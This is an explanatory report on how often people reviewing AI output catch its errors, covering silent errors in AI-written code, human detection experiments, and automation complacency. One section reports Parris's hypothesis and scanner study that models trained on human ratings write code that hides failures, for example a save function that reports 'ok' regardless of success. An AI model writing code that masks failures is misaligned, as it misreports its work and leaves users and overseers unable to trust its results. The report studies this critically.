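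Abstentions also take people's time. Suppose an abstention takes someone 10 minutes to handle and an escaped error loses 600 minutes, as in the earlier examples. Ignoring review time, abstaining is worthwhile if the chance that the answer is wrong and will pass review is above 10/600, or about 1.7%. A malformed formula may well indicate a risk that high. "Neither follows" is a less reliable sign, because it is sometimes the correct answer.

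### Programs that run and get the wrong number

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on how often code fails in a way that anyone would notice. Necula had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions from the databases of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, including questions about gaps between men's and women's unemployment and rankings of countries. A program counted as correct only if it ran and got the dataset, filters, layout, values and unit right.

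Necula compared four conditions and ran each question three times in each. In the first, the model got only the question, the name of the dataset and the required output format. The second added a card listing the dataset's codes and units (metadata). The third and fourth kept the card and allowed up to three attempts if a program failed a safety check, crashed or produced output in the wrong format. Before retrying, the model saw the error messages in the third condition but received only the original request again in the fourth.

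| Outcome of 90 runs | Question only | With metadata | Retries with error messages | Retries without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 46 | 69 | 69 |
| No usable output | 19 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Usable output, but wrong | 46 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| Wrong share of usable outputs | 64.8% | 33.3% | 23.3% | 20.7% |

Like Yan and colleagues, Necula calls the usable but wrong outputs silent errors because the system gave no warning. Better information and more attempts helped reduce silent errors from 64.8% to 20.7% of the usable outputs. The metadata did most to stop the model from selecting the wrong data. Wrong filters caused 39 silent errors without the metadata card and four with it.

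The retries, by contrast, cut the error rate from 49% to 23% mostly by removing failures that were already visible. A reviewer who rejected programs that failed and accepted everything else would accept 23 wrong outputs out of 90 with metadata and one attempt, and 21 with retries and error messages.

Retries created a few silent errors. In the condition with error messages, 20 runs failed at first and all eventually produced usable output, but six of the results were wrong. Without messages, 15 runs failed at first and three ended up as silent errors. The retries were still worthwhile, because they added 23 correct answers and slightly reduced the number of silent errors. But an organisation that used crashes as a warning sign would have seen failures drop from 23% of runs to none, while 23% of the answers were still wrong.

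The error messages made no measurable difference to accuracy. Both retry conditions produced 69 correct answers, but with only 30 questions, Necula can't rule out a difference of about 12 percentage points either way. This makes sense if most of the remaining mistakes have nothing to do with running the program. An error message can show that a variable is undefined, but not that the model has confused percentages with percentage points.

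A reviewer would probably notice some of the silent errors. Of the 21 that remained in the condition with error messages, nine had the wrong layout, which might stand out if someone asked for a ranking and got a single figure. The other twelve look harder to spot without going back to the data. Six of them had the wrong unit, four had the wrong values and two used the wrong filters.

Many of the visible failures came from rules that Necula had added, so they don't show which errors would be visible without those rules. In the first condition, 13 of the 19 failures were programs that printed something other than a single object in the required format. With metadata and one attempt, 15 of the 21 failures were programs that a safety check rejected for importing a standard Python module. In ordinary use, some of these programs might have given an answer, right or wrong.

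Strict rules also cause false alarms. Necula first ran the experiment without telling the model exactly how to label the entries in a ranking or write the unit. With retries and error messages, only 48 of 90 answers passed. When Necula rescored them, accepting any label for the ranking entries, about 67 passed, so the original check had rejected about 19 answers whose content was right.

Necula recommends also checking each program's dataset, codes, layout, unit and calculation against a written specification, and having the system abstain or ask for help when no such check is possible. The experiment didn't test this. It also had no condition in which the model answered directly, so it shows how visible a program's errors are but not whether a direct answer would have been better or worse.

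### Wrong answers and crashes in programming contests

Programming contests show a similar split on very different tasks. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 problems from the contest site Codeforces. Each model had one attempt per problem and had to write a plan and a proof before the code.

| Result | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
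|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 116 | 200 |
| Wrong answer | 183 | 80 |
| Invalid code | 6 | 31 |
| Crashed while running | 10 | 3 |
| Ran out of time | 0 | 1 |

Wrong answers made up 92.0% of GPT-4o's failures and 69.6% of Claude's. A larger share of Claude's failures were therefore visible, mostly because it was told to write a proof. With the long text in front of the code, Claude often broke the formatting rules, and the testing software couldn't run the result. When Jha and Jha asked for code alone, Claude failed on 119 problems, about as many as before, but only nine of those failures were invalid code.

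GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February 2026, and both have more capable successors. A newer model would solve more of these problems, but crashes would not necessarily make up a larger share of its failures. The better of these two models still had far more wrong answers than crashes, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 had no crashes left in Necula's condition with retries and error messages.

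The contest results also show how useful it is to have test cases with known answers. Jha and Jha identified the wrong answers by running each program on up to three public test cases and comparing the output with the expected result, which anyone with those cases could have done. Someone who only looked for crashes would have missed all 183 wrong answers. Since three cases are few, programs that passed may still fail on other inputs, so the true number of wrong programs is probably higher.

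Contest problems come with worked examples, but most office tasks don't. The analyst with the spending totals has to find a test case with a known answer, such as last year's payments or a ten-row table added up by hand. Such a test will reveal that a program adds up the wrong column, but not a mistake that depends on something new in this year's data, such as a second currency.

### The choice of programming language

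Some faults stop a program in one language and pass unnoticed in another. A common type of whole number in Java can't be larger than 2,147,483,647. If a calculation goes past this limit, the result wraps around to the lowest negative number and continues from there. Suppose a department spent €50 million and a Java program uses this type to add up the payments in cents. The true total is 5,000,000,000 cents, but the program reports 705,032,704, or about €7.05 million. In Rust, a language with stricter checks, the same sum stops the program with an error if the programmer compiles it in debug mode.

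In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) collected 86,726 programs that had failed to compile or had crashed. Seven AI models had written them in C, C++, Java and Rust for 1,651 contest-style problems. With the standard prompt, such overflows caused 2,508 crashes in Rust (44% of all crashes in that language), 220 in Java, 145 in C and 62 in C++.

The models are unlikely to have made ten or more times as many overflow mistakes in Rust as in the other three languages. According to Nogueira and colleagues, those languages let most of the mistakes pass, and the programs carry on with a wrong number. Crashes from misread input follow the same pattern, with 1,264 in Rust and 1,045 in Java but only 69 in C++ and 36 in C. The usual input functions in C and C++ skip over blank lines and spaces, so a program that expects the wrong format can read the wrong values without stopping.

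The data don't show how many overflows went unnoticed, because Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran and gave wrong output. The models were also mostly small or old, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But how a programming language handles overflow doesn't depend on the model, so the difference in visibility will remain as long as models make such mistakes.

A firm can choose a language or settings that stop the program on a fault, so that the same mistakes cause more crashes and fewer silent errors. Counting only crashes would make the stricter language look less reliable. A later section covers systems that go further and deliberately make failures obvious.

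Nogueira and colleagues also found that crashes can turn into silent errors during repair. Most of the models got up to two more attempts after seeing the test results. For each common type of crash, between 20% and 34% of the programs then ran but gave wrong output, while at most 10% passed all the tests. In Necula's experiment, most of the repaired programs were correct, but some also ran and gave wrong output. The model was newer, so repair may be getting safer, but the tasks were also different.

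### Does AI-written code hide its failures?

A program can also hide a fault that the language would have exposed. When an operation fails, the language raises an exception, which stops the program unless the code handles it. Code can also swallow the exception, which means catching it and continuing without reporting the failure. In the spending example, the program might treat any amount it can't read as zero. The "n/a" cell would no longer cause a crash, but a real payment of "€12,400" stored as text would also count as zero, making the total too low.

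Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, proposes that the way companies train AI models makes them more likely than people to write code that hides failures. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters tend to score a crash lower than a wrong or incomplete result. Over many rounds of training, this could teach a model to write programs that keep running even when their results are wrong or incomplete. Parris gives the example of a function that tries to save data and reports "ok" whether or not it succeeded.

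To test for the pattern, Parris ran a scanner on 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 files from human programmers, matched by language and size. The scanner flagged poor exception handling about 42% more often in the AI files (263 times against 185). In total, it reported 0.435 serious findings per AI file and 0.242 per human file, and the AI files had more in each of the three languages. The human files had more problems with unsupervised background tasks (96 against 80), so the scanner did not flag every kind of problem more often in AI code.

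This is some support for the pattern, but not much for the hypothesis that training teaches models to hide failures. Parris designed the scanner to find the problems that the hypothesis predicts, and some of the code it flags may be deliberate and harmless. The AI and human files also came from different projects, which may need different amounts of exception handling. In a smaller pilot with 300 files of each kind, the difference was clear in JavaScript but absent in Python. The hypothesis is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the same model before and after training on human ratings, which Parris lists as future work.

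If the hypothesis is right, crashes would become a less reliable sign of errors in method A. A reviewer could still notice the line that suppresses the exception, provided they know what it does.

### What code makes visible

In these studies, a reviewer who checked only whether a program ran would catch fewer than half of the errors. They would catch 8% of the errors in GPT-4o's contest programs and 30% in Claude's. In Necula's experiment, they would catch 48% with metadata and one attempt, and none with retries and error messages. For DS-STAR, the data analysis agent that Yan and colleagues examined, the share was about 30%.

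Crashes alone fall far short of the 70% detection rate that method A needed to beat method B. The remaining detections have to come from people who read the code or try it on known cases, or from additional checks. The required rate is lower if code also makes fewer errors. If both methods made the same number of errors, A would only have to beat B's detection rate of 25%.

None of these studies gave people both written code and direct answers to check and counted the errors they caught in each. Such an experiment would run the same tasks through the same model twice, once with code and once without, and give reviewers equal time for each. Without it, the claim that people notice more errors in code than in direct answers has only argument and indirect evidence to support it, including the experiments with people in the next section.

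What the existing studies do show is that visibility depends on the kind of fault. The spending total could go wrong in several ways.

| Fault | Code route | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| An amount is stored as text | Usually a crash, unless the code hides it | The model may skip or misread the amount |
| Mistake in adding up | Rare, apart from faults such as overflow | The total may look normal |
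| Wrong column | Runs normally, but the column name is in the code | Visible only if the model describes its steps |
| Wrong definition of the financial year | Runs normally, but the dates are in the code | Visible only if the model states the dates |
| December's payments are missing | Runs normally, and the code looks correct | The total may look normal |

Code helps most with the first two faults, because the computer does the arithmetic and often stops when it can't continue. If the code uses the wrong column or the wrong year, the computer follows the wrong instructions exactly. Reading the code then helps only a reviewer who knows what the analyst wanted. Someone who doesn't know that the department's financial year starts in April will see nothing odd in a program that starts the year in January.

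A direct answer can come with an explanation that names the column and the dates, which would remove part of code's advantage. But the explanation may not match what the model did, whereas a program's instructions determine its result. With either method, the analyst needs a figure from another source, such as the bank statements, to find the missing payments.

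## Experiments on how well people spot AI errors

Experiments with human reviewers partly fill this gap. Most measure how many AI errors people miss in one setting. They can help a firm judge whether its reviewers are likely to catch closer to 25% of errors or 90%, but they don't compare more visible errors with less visible ones. A few experiments do make that comparison, by changing the kind of error or by showing people the same reasoning in a different form, so they are more useful for choosing between methods A and B.

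### How many errors people miss

In a small 2023 study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, participants missed 39.34% of the wrong answers. Models have changed so much since then that this figure is only a starting point.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. Two of these errors were false statements, a misspelt drug name and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two were omissions. One draft missed signs of a possible blood clot, and another treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

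PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* found that the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the errors on average. At least 13 of them missed each error. The average is so close to that minimum that all four errors must have had similar detection rates, so false statements were about as hard to spot as omissions. This is weak evidence about omissions in general because there were only two errors of each kind. Neither summary includes a false alarm rate.

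Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged, and at least another fifth edited it but left the error in. Nevertheless, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. Inattention probably explains many of these misses, because a physician who reads a misspelt drug name closely will usually recognise it.

### Plausible answers in place of refusals

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied how errors changed as developers built larger models and trained them to follow instructions. The work is now mainly of historical interest, since all 32 models date from 2023 or earlier. The researchers tested the models on addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text editing, phrasing each question in 15 ways. They classed each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant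 answer, which is close to an abstention, either declines the question or fails to address it.

The larger and better-trained models gave more correct answers. They also avoided fewer questions, and often answered incorrectly instead. GPT-4 avoided almost none. The models did not reliably avoid harder questions more often than easier ones. Users can easily see when an early model has not answered, but they may well accept a later model's plausible wrong answer.

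The researchers then asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether answers were correct. They considered a level of difficulty safe if the model made few errors there and people caught most of them. Only easy additions and some anagrams met both conditions, so no level of difficulty was safe across all tasks. The safe range was wider for anagrams because they are hard to solve but easy to check. Anyone can confirm that "quoting" uses exactly the letters in "ngiotuq", whereas confirming the largest city within 98 km of Altea takes a map and population figures. People could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject answers to those questions more often.

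Later work covers newer models but not how well people can check them. *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a Universitat Politècnica de València press release about the paper, reports that two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still did not abstain when they should have.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 conversations between people and chatbots. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When Potts and Sudhof replaced the chatbots' replies with those of three current models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible in this sense. The results are good evidence that newer models fail less often, but they don't show how often people notice errors, because users may notice an error without complaining and no user received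 the replacement replies.

### Which kinds of error people notice

Two larger experiments compared different kinds of error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) used AI explanations of moral judgements about a picture and a short text. They made three faulty versions of sound explanations by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 paid online participants read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

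Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task closer to the spending totals. They showed 2,784 online participants ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. Four or seven of the ten figures were wrong, depending on the group.

| Kind of error | Share caught | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled figure, such as two swapped digits | 82% | Beck and colleagues |
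| Figure from the wrong year or emissions category | 77% | Beck and colleagues |
| Contradiction | 69% | Park and colleagues |
| Invented detail | 66% | Park and colleagues |
| Missing step | 39% | Park and colleagues |
| Figure that doesn't meet the task's definitions | 31% | Beck and colleagues |

The tasks differ too much to compare detection rates between experiments, but the pattern within each is similar. People caught most errors that contradicted something on the screen. They caught far fewer when they had to work out what was missing or apply a rule, even though the emissions rules were at the bottom of every screen. For the spending totals, this suggests a reviewer who reads the program is more likely to notice a wrong column than a wrong definition of the financial year.

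Park and colleagues found that participants also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so the 39% for missing steps is only 24 percentage points above the false alarm rate. In the emissions experiment, participants needed to know about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to confirm one correct figure. Only 21% accepted it, a false alarm rate of 79%. Difficult rules can therefore lead people to reject correct outputs as well as accept wrong ones.

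Virk and Liu noticed that their marketing and sales professionals also had trouble spotting omissions. When the AI suggested new variables for predicting sales, no participant named one it had missed. Participants more often objected to things the AI had done, such as using faulty logic.

Omissions also seem to be common. In unaltered explanations from six AI models, Park and colleagues found more omissions than any other kind of error. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. Because people tend to overlook omissions, omissions may make up a larger share of errors than such comments suggest.

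### Laying out the steps

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) changed how the reasoning looked, whereas the experiments above changed the errors. The researchers assigned each of 125 people to one of four displays of AI solutions to school maths problems. Each person checked ten solutions and had to point out the faulty step in any that were wrong.

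| Display | Score | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| Text in separate steps | 80.6% | About 60 |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | About 60 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 57.9 |

People checked better and slightly faster with each of the three new displays, but the code-like format accounted for little of the improvement. Each new display also included a summary of the problem and used colours to link every number to its source. With those aids, people scored only about two points higher with code-like lines than with text. They also couldn't run the lines on a case with a known answer, as they could with a real program.

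The scores probably overstate how well people would do in ordinary work. Of the 500 solutions in the pool, 450 were wrong, so someone who suspected every solution would usually have been right. A single score also doesn't show whether a display helped people recognise errors or just made them more suspicious.

Virk and Liu's surveys are the closest test of whether a readable method helps non-experts with realistic work. Participants saw only a description of what the code did, which the researchers corrected where it didn't match the program. Eight of the nine people who saw the steps separately noticed the untested price range described earlier, but only four of nine did when the researchers also listed two alternatives to each step.

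The technical detail in the alternatives may have distracted people from the problem. Two participants said they focused too much on methods. But on four of the eight tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin. Most of those flaws were unrelated to the alternatives, so the extra text may have prompted people to think harder about the whole analysis.

With groups this small, all of these differences could be due to chance. The second survey, which introduced the separate steps, also used newly generated analyses, so its participants checked different text from the first group. Separate steps alone made a substantial difference for only one flaw, the price range. They probably help when the mistake is obvious once someone sees the step, but not when the person has to judge whether a statistical method is suitable.

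The conditions were otherwise favourable. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the best three earned a bonus. Every analysis had at least one flaw, so the experiment could not measure a false alarm rate. Some objections were still mistaken. For example, one participant thought the AI should use more data to test a model than to train it.

The warnings about the AI's mistakes may also have made participants more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But these figures count anyone who remembered noticing at least one error, which is much easier than catching most of them.

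### Suggested answers

An AI can also help reviewers by suggesting answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, first had more than 420 online participants answer questions without help, on tasks ranging from science and long documents to spotting deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, and the participants' majority vote got 49.9% right. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, or about 29% of the model's errors. To catch the rest, a reviewer would need more than these participants' knowledge.

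For questions on which the model was least confident, the researchers then showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. About two thirds of the overall improvement came from the 38% of questions the model had got right. People mostly adopted correct suggestions and didn't get much better at rejecting wrong ones. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

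The researchers also had the model split each question into parts and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. The improvements people made with this method were not mainly on questions the model had got right. The method raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions and made no difference to spotting deception. In the deception tasks, the model divided up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Splitting a task can therefore hide an error that none of the parts covers.

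### Confident wording and AI labels

Some features change how readily people accept an output but don't help them check it. When Park and colleagues varied the wording of their explanations, confident phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds that someone would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. With that reduction, a detection rate of 50% would fall to about 38%. The estimate also includes explanations that had no errors, so part of the effect may be fewer false alarms.

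Confident wording barely changed how much people said they trusted the system, so a firm that only surveyed its reviewers about trust would have missed the effect. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly reports that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from people who evaluate AI answers.

A label saying who produced a judgment can also affect how well people spot errors in it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, because the student had either four correct answers and deserved an 8, or one and deserved a 2. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and the others that an AI had.

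| Proposed grade | Average gap from the fair grade, human label | Average gap from the fair grade, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated this effect at 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap with the human label. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. Teachers who accepted the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off, so a large part of the error remained in every group.

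Anyone could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers, so the experiment is better evidence of teachers' willingness to overrule a grade than of their ability to see that it is wrong. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes the result to people taking strictness as a sign of competence. That is plausible, but the teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own grade. They also rated AI graders as less able than human ones, even when the proposed grade was harsh.

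The effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology, although chance may explain some of these differences. People who know more about technology may not make better reviewers. Every proposed grade was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the AI label also made teachers less likely to change correct grades.

### The effort of correcting an error

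A reviewer who notices an error may still let it pass if rejecting it takes work. Beck and colleagues tested this by having half their participants type in the correct emissions figure whenever they rejected the AI's. The others only had to mark the figure as incorrect.

People who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work made people more reluctant to reject figures without making them worse at distinguishing wrong figures from correct ones.

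That can still lose more time than it saves. At the earlier figures of 600 minutes per escape and 10 per false alarm, a firm would have to avoid about 60 false alarms to make up for one additional escape. The problem may be worse with method B. A reviewer can fix a program that adds up the wrong column by changing the column name and running it again, but to correct a direct answer they have to calculate the total some other way. A firm can avoid this by letting reviewers reject a total without supplying the right one.

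Reviewers' attitudes mattered more than the typing. About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also raised more false alarms. But four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favoured suspicious people. If nearly all the figures had been right, false alarms would have affected scores more, and the sceptics might have lost their advantage.

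### Experiments and ordinary review

Even the lowest error rate in these experiments, 22% in the physicians' drafts, is high for a system in regular use. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites Asgari and colleagues' study of AI-written clinical notes, which found rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as the next section discusses, so detection rates in ordinary work may be lower than in most of these experiments.

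Planted errors could bias the results in either direction. Researchers need to know the right answer, so they tend to plant clear-cut errors, whereas many real errors are matters of degree. But a planted error can also be harder to spot than a typical real one if it is the only flaw in a careful text. Beck and colleagues reduced this problem by copying the kinds of errors that language models had made on the same task.

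Most of the participants were paid online workers, who lose little by missing an error. They also don't know the material as well as someone who works with it every day. An analyst who remembers last year's total, for example, would probably question one twice as high. However, the physicians were experts and still missed two thirds of the errors, though they were working in a simulation with no patient waiting.

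In the emissions experiment, half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. This made little difference, though the bonus was small. Higher pay did help in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, probably because people can reliably find an error in a maze if they put in more effort.

None of these experiments compared a tight deadline with a generous one. Beck and colleagues recorded how long people took and found almost no correlation between time and accuracy. After adjusting for other differences, slower participants missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. This partly supports the search model, in which longer checking finds more errors. But people chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more careful. More time also can't help someone recognize that a figure breaks a rule they don't understand.

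### What raises detection, and by how much

As calculated earlier, method A lets fewer errors through only if reviewers miss method B's errors at more than 2.5 times the rate they miss A's. Some of the experiments allow a rough comparison with this figure.

| Comparison | Share missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions as ordinary text or as a diagram | 26.5% or 14.4% | 1.8 |
| Missing step or invented detail | 60.6% or 33.7% | 1.8 |
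| Figure that doesn't meet the definitions or garbled figure | 69% or 18% | 3.8 |
| Untested price range in a paragraph or in separate steps | 50% or 11% | 4.5 |

The first ratio treats the maths scores as detection rates, and the last is based on one flaw and 19 people. The two comparisons between kinds of error come from much larger groups. They suggest that easier detection can make up for 2.5 times as many errors, but only if the errors are of a much more noticeable kind. Displaying the same reasoning more clearly may justify a somewhat higher error rate, though probably not one as high as A's.

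Showing the AI's work in separate steps and linking each number to its source are the most promising ways to make a given error easier to find. Both let people check one thing at a time against something they can see. Confident wording and an AI label give them nothing to check. Correct suggested answers can improve people's results without making them better at catching the AI's mistakes.

For the spending totals, the firm should therefore find out which kinds of errors each method makes before it compares error rates. If most of A's errors are wrong columns, reviewers who read the code have a good chance of catching them. If most are wrong definitions, reviewers could easily catch a smaller share of A's errors than of the other method's.

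## How reliable automation changes the people who watch it

In the examples so far, reviewers miss a larger share of method B's errors because those errors are harder to recognise. They may also miss a larger share because there are fewer errors to find. A reviewer who finds a mistake in only one total in a hundred, rather than one in ten, may start to skim. The lower error rate would then reduce the detection rate, and the firm would lose part of the improvement.

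### How far detection has to fall

Suppose B's errors looked exactly like A's, so that reviewers who paid the same attention would catch 90% of them. Out of 1,000 totals, they would miss 10 of A's 100 errors and 4 of B's 40. They would miss more errors with B than with A only if they caught fewer than 30 of B's 40, a detection rate below 75%.

As with the earlier ratio of 2.5, a method that makes f times fewer errors lets more through only if the share reviewers miss rises more than f times. That share can't exceed 100%, so inattention can do the most damage where review used to work well. If reviewers miss 10% of A's errors, a method with less than a tenth as many will always let fewer through, even if nobody checks it. If they miss two thirds, as the physicians did with AI-drafted messages, any cut in the error rate of more than a third is an improvement, even if the physicians stop catching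 errors altogether.

### Failures in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people monitor automation poorly. Forty people flew a simple simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to notice.

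For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine noticed far fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. When participants monitored by hand, they detected more than 70% of malfunctions, according to a review by Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*.

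Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the difference to complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. The difference disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task. They then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

This experiment mainly shows the effect of constant reliability. It doesn't settle whether a lower error rate makes people worse at detecting failures, but other work suggests that it does. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) compared highly reliable systems and also found that people monitored the more reliable ones less well.

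The amount of work the automation does also matters. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found that people with more automation performed better in normal operation but coped worse when it failed. This was most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. A reviewer who gets a finished total and an "approve" button may therefore cope worse when the automation fails than one who gets a sorted list of payments.

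### When errors are rare

Psychologists have studied a related problem in people who search images for targets such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

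The share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, but targets had also become 50 times rarer. In 1,000 images, people would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets were common and 3 of 10 when they were rare. If the targets were errors, far fewer would go unnoticed in total.

The balance can be different when something is extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If those averages held for items appearing exactly 1% and 0.15% of the time, players would miss the rarer item more often in total, about 110 times in 100,000 searches compared with about 80 for the more common one.

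In the original paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared lowered its detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Mitroff, one of the researchers, thinks the players gave less priority to items they hardly ever saw. A reviewer who often finds wrong columns might similarly pay little attention to a kind of mistake that turns up once in 1,000 totals.

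### Looking less, stopping sooner and demanding more evidence

People can miss more errors for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

People who watch reliable automation may look at it less because they give their attention to other work. Merritt and colleagues describe eye-tracking studies in which people who missed automation failures had spent less time looking at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. When researchers moved that part to the centre of the screen, people still became complacent. This suggests that having the information in front of people isn't enough if their minds are on another task. An analyst who has to approve totals while writing a report is in much the same position.

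People may also stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. Sometimes people simply get so used to pressing the "nothing here" button that they press it too quickly, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes.

A second look may help with this. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe had people search for a letter T among Ls and showed them each display twice. When the letters were easy to see, missing a T the first time didn't make people more likely to miss it the second time. If someone misses 10% of such targets at random, two looks would reduce the share missed to 1%. But when the letters were faint, people missed some of the same Ts both times. Half of the displays contained a T, so the experiment doesn't show how well a second look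 works when targets are rare.

Finally, people may see something odd but demand more evidence before they report it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say one was present, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not clearly change.

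In a simple model of the spending totals, a reviewer gives each total a suspicion score, which averages 0 for correct totals and 2.5 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A reviewer who rejects every total scoring above 1.25 catches 89% of errors and raises false alarms on 11% of correct totals. For method A, this threshold is best if missing an error is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. With B's lower error rate, the best threshold rises to 1.64, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of correct totals.

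| Out of 1,000 totals | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, threshold 1.25 | 11 | 95 |
| Method B, threshold 1.25 | 4 | 101 |
| Method B, threshold 1.64 | 8 | 48 |

The higher threshold cancels more than half of B's advantage, but B still lets fewer errors through. The reviewer is right to raise it, because preventing 53 false alarms is worth four extra misses at these costs. A real reviewer might raise the threshold too far, but a falling detection rate doesn't prove that.

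The effect may be smaller in ordinary review than in these experiments. Most of the experiments compared a prevalence of around 50% with one of 2% to 5%, and Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew with the size of the gap. The gap between A and B is only six percentage points. People also shifted more when they were told after every image whether they had been right, and reviewers of AI output seldom get such feedback. In one driving experiment, the effect appeared only when drivers got this feedback. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, a sign that journals may have published striking results more readily than weak ones.

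### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The experiments described so far used simulators and images. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested professionals on work close to their normal job. He hired 181 recruiters, asked each to decide which of 44 job applicants had the maths skills for an interview, and promised a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications came from an international skills survey, so he knew how well each applicant had done in maths.

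The recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was and practised with it first. The table gives Dell'Acqua's estimates for the last 32 applications.

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
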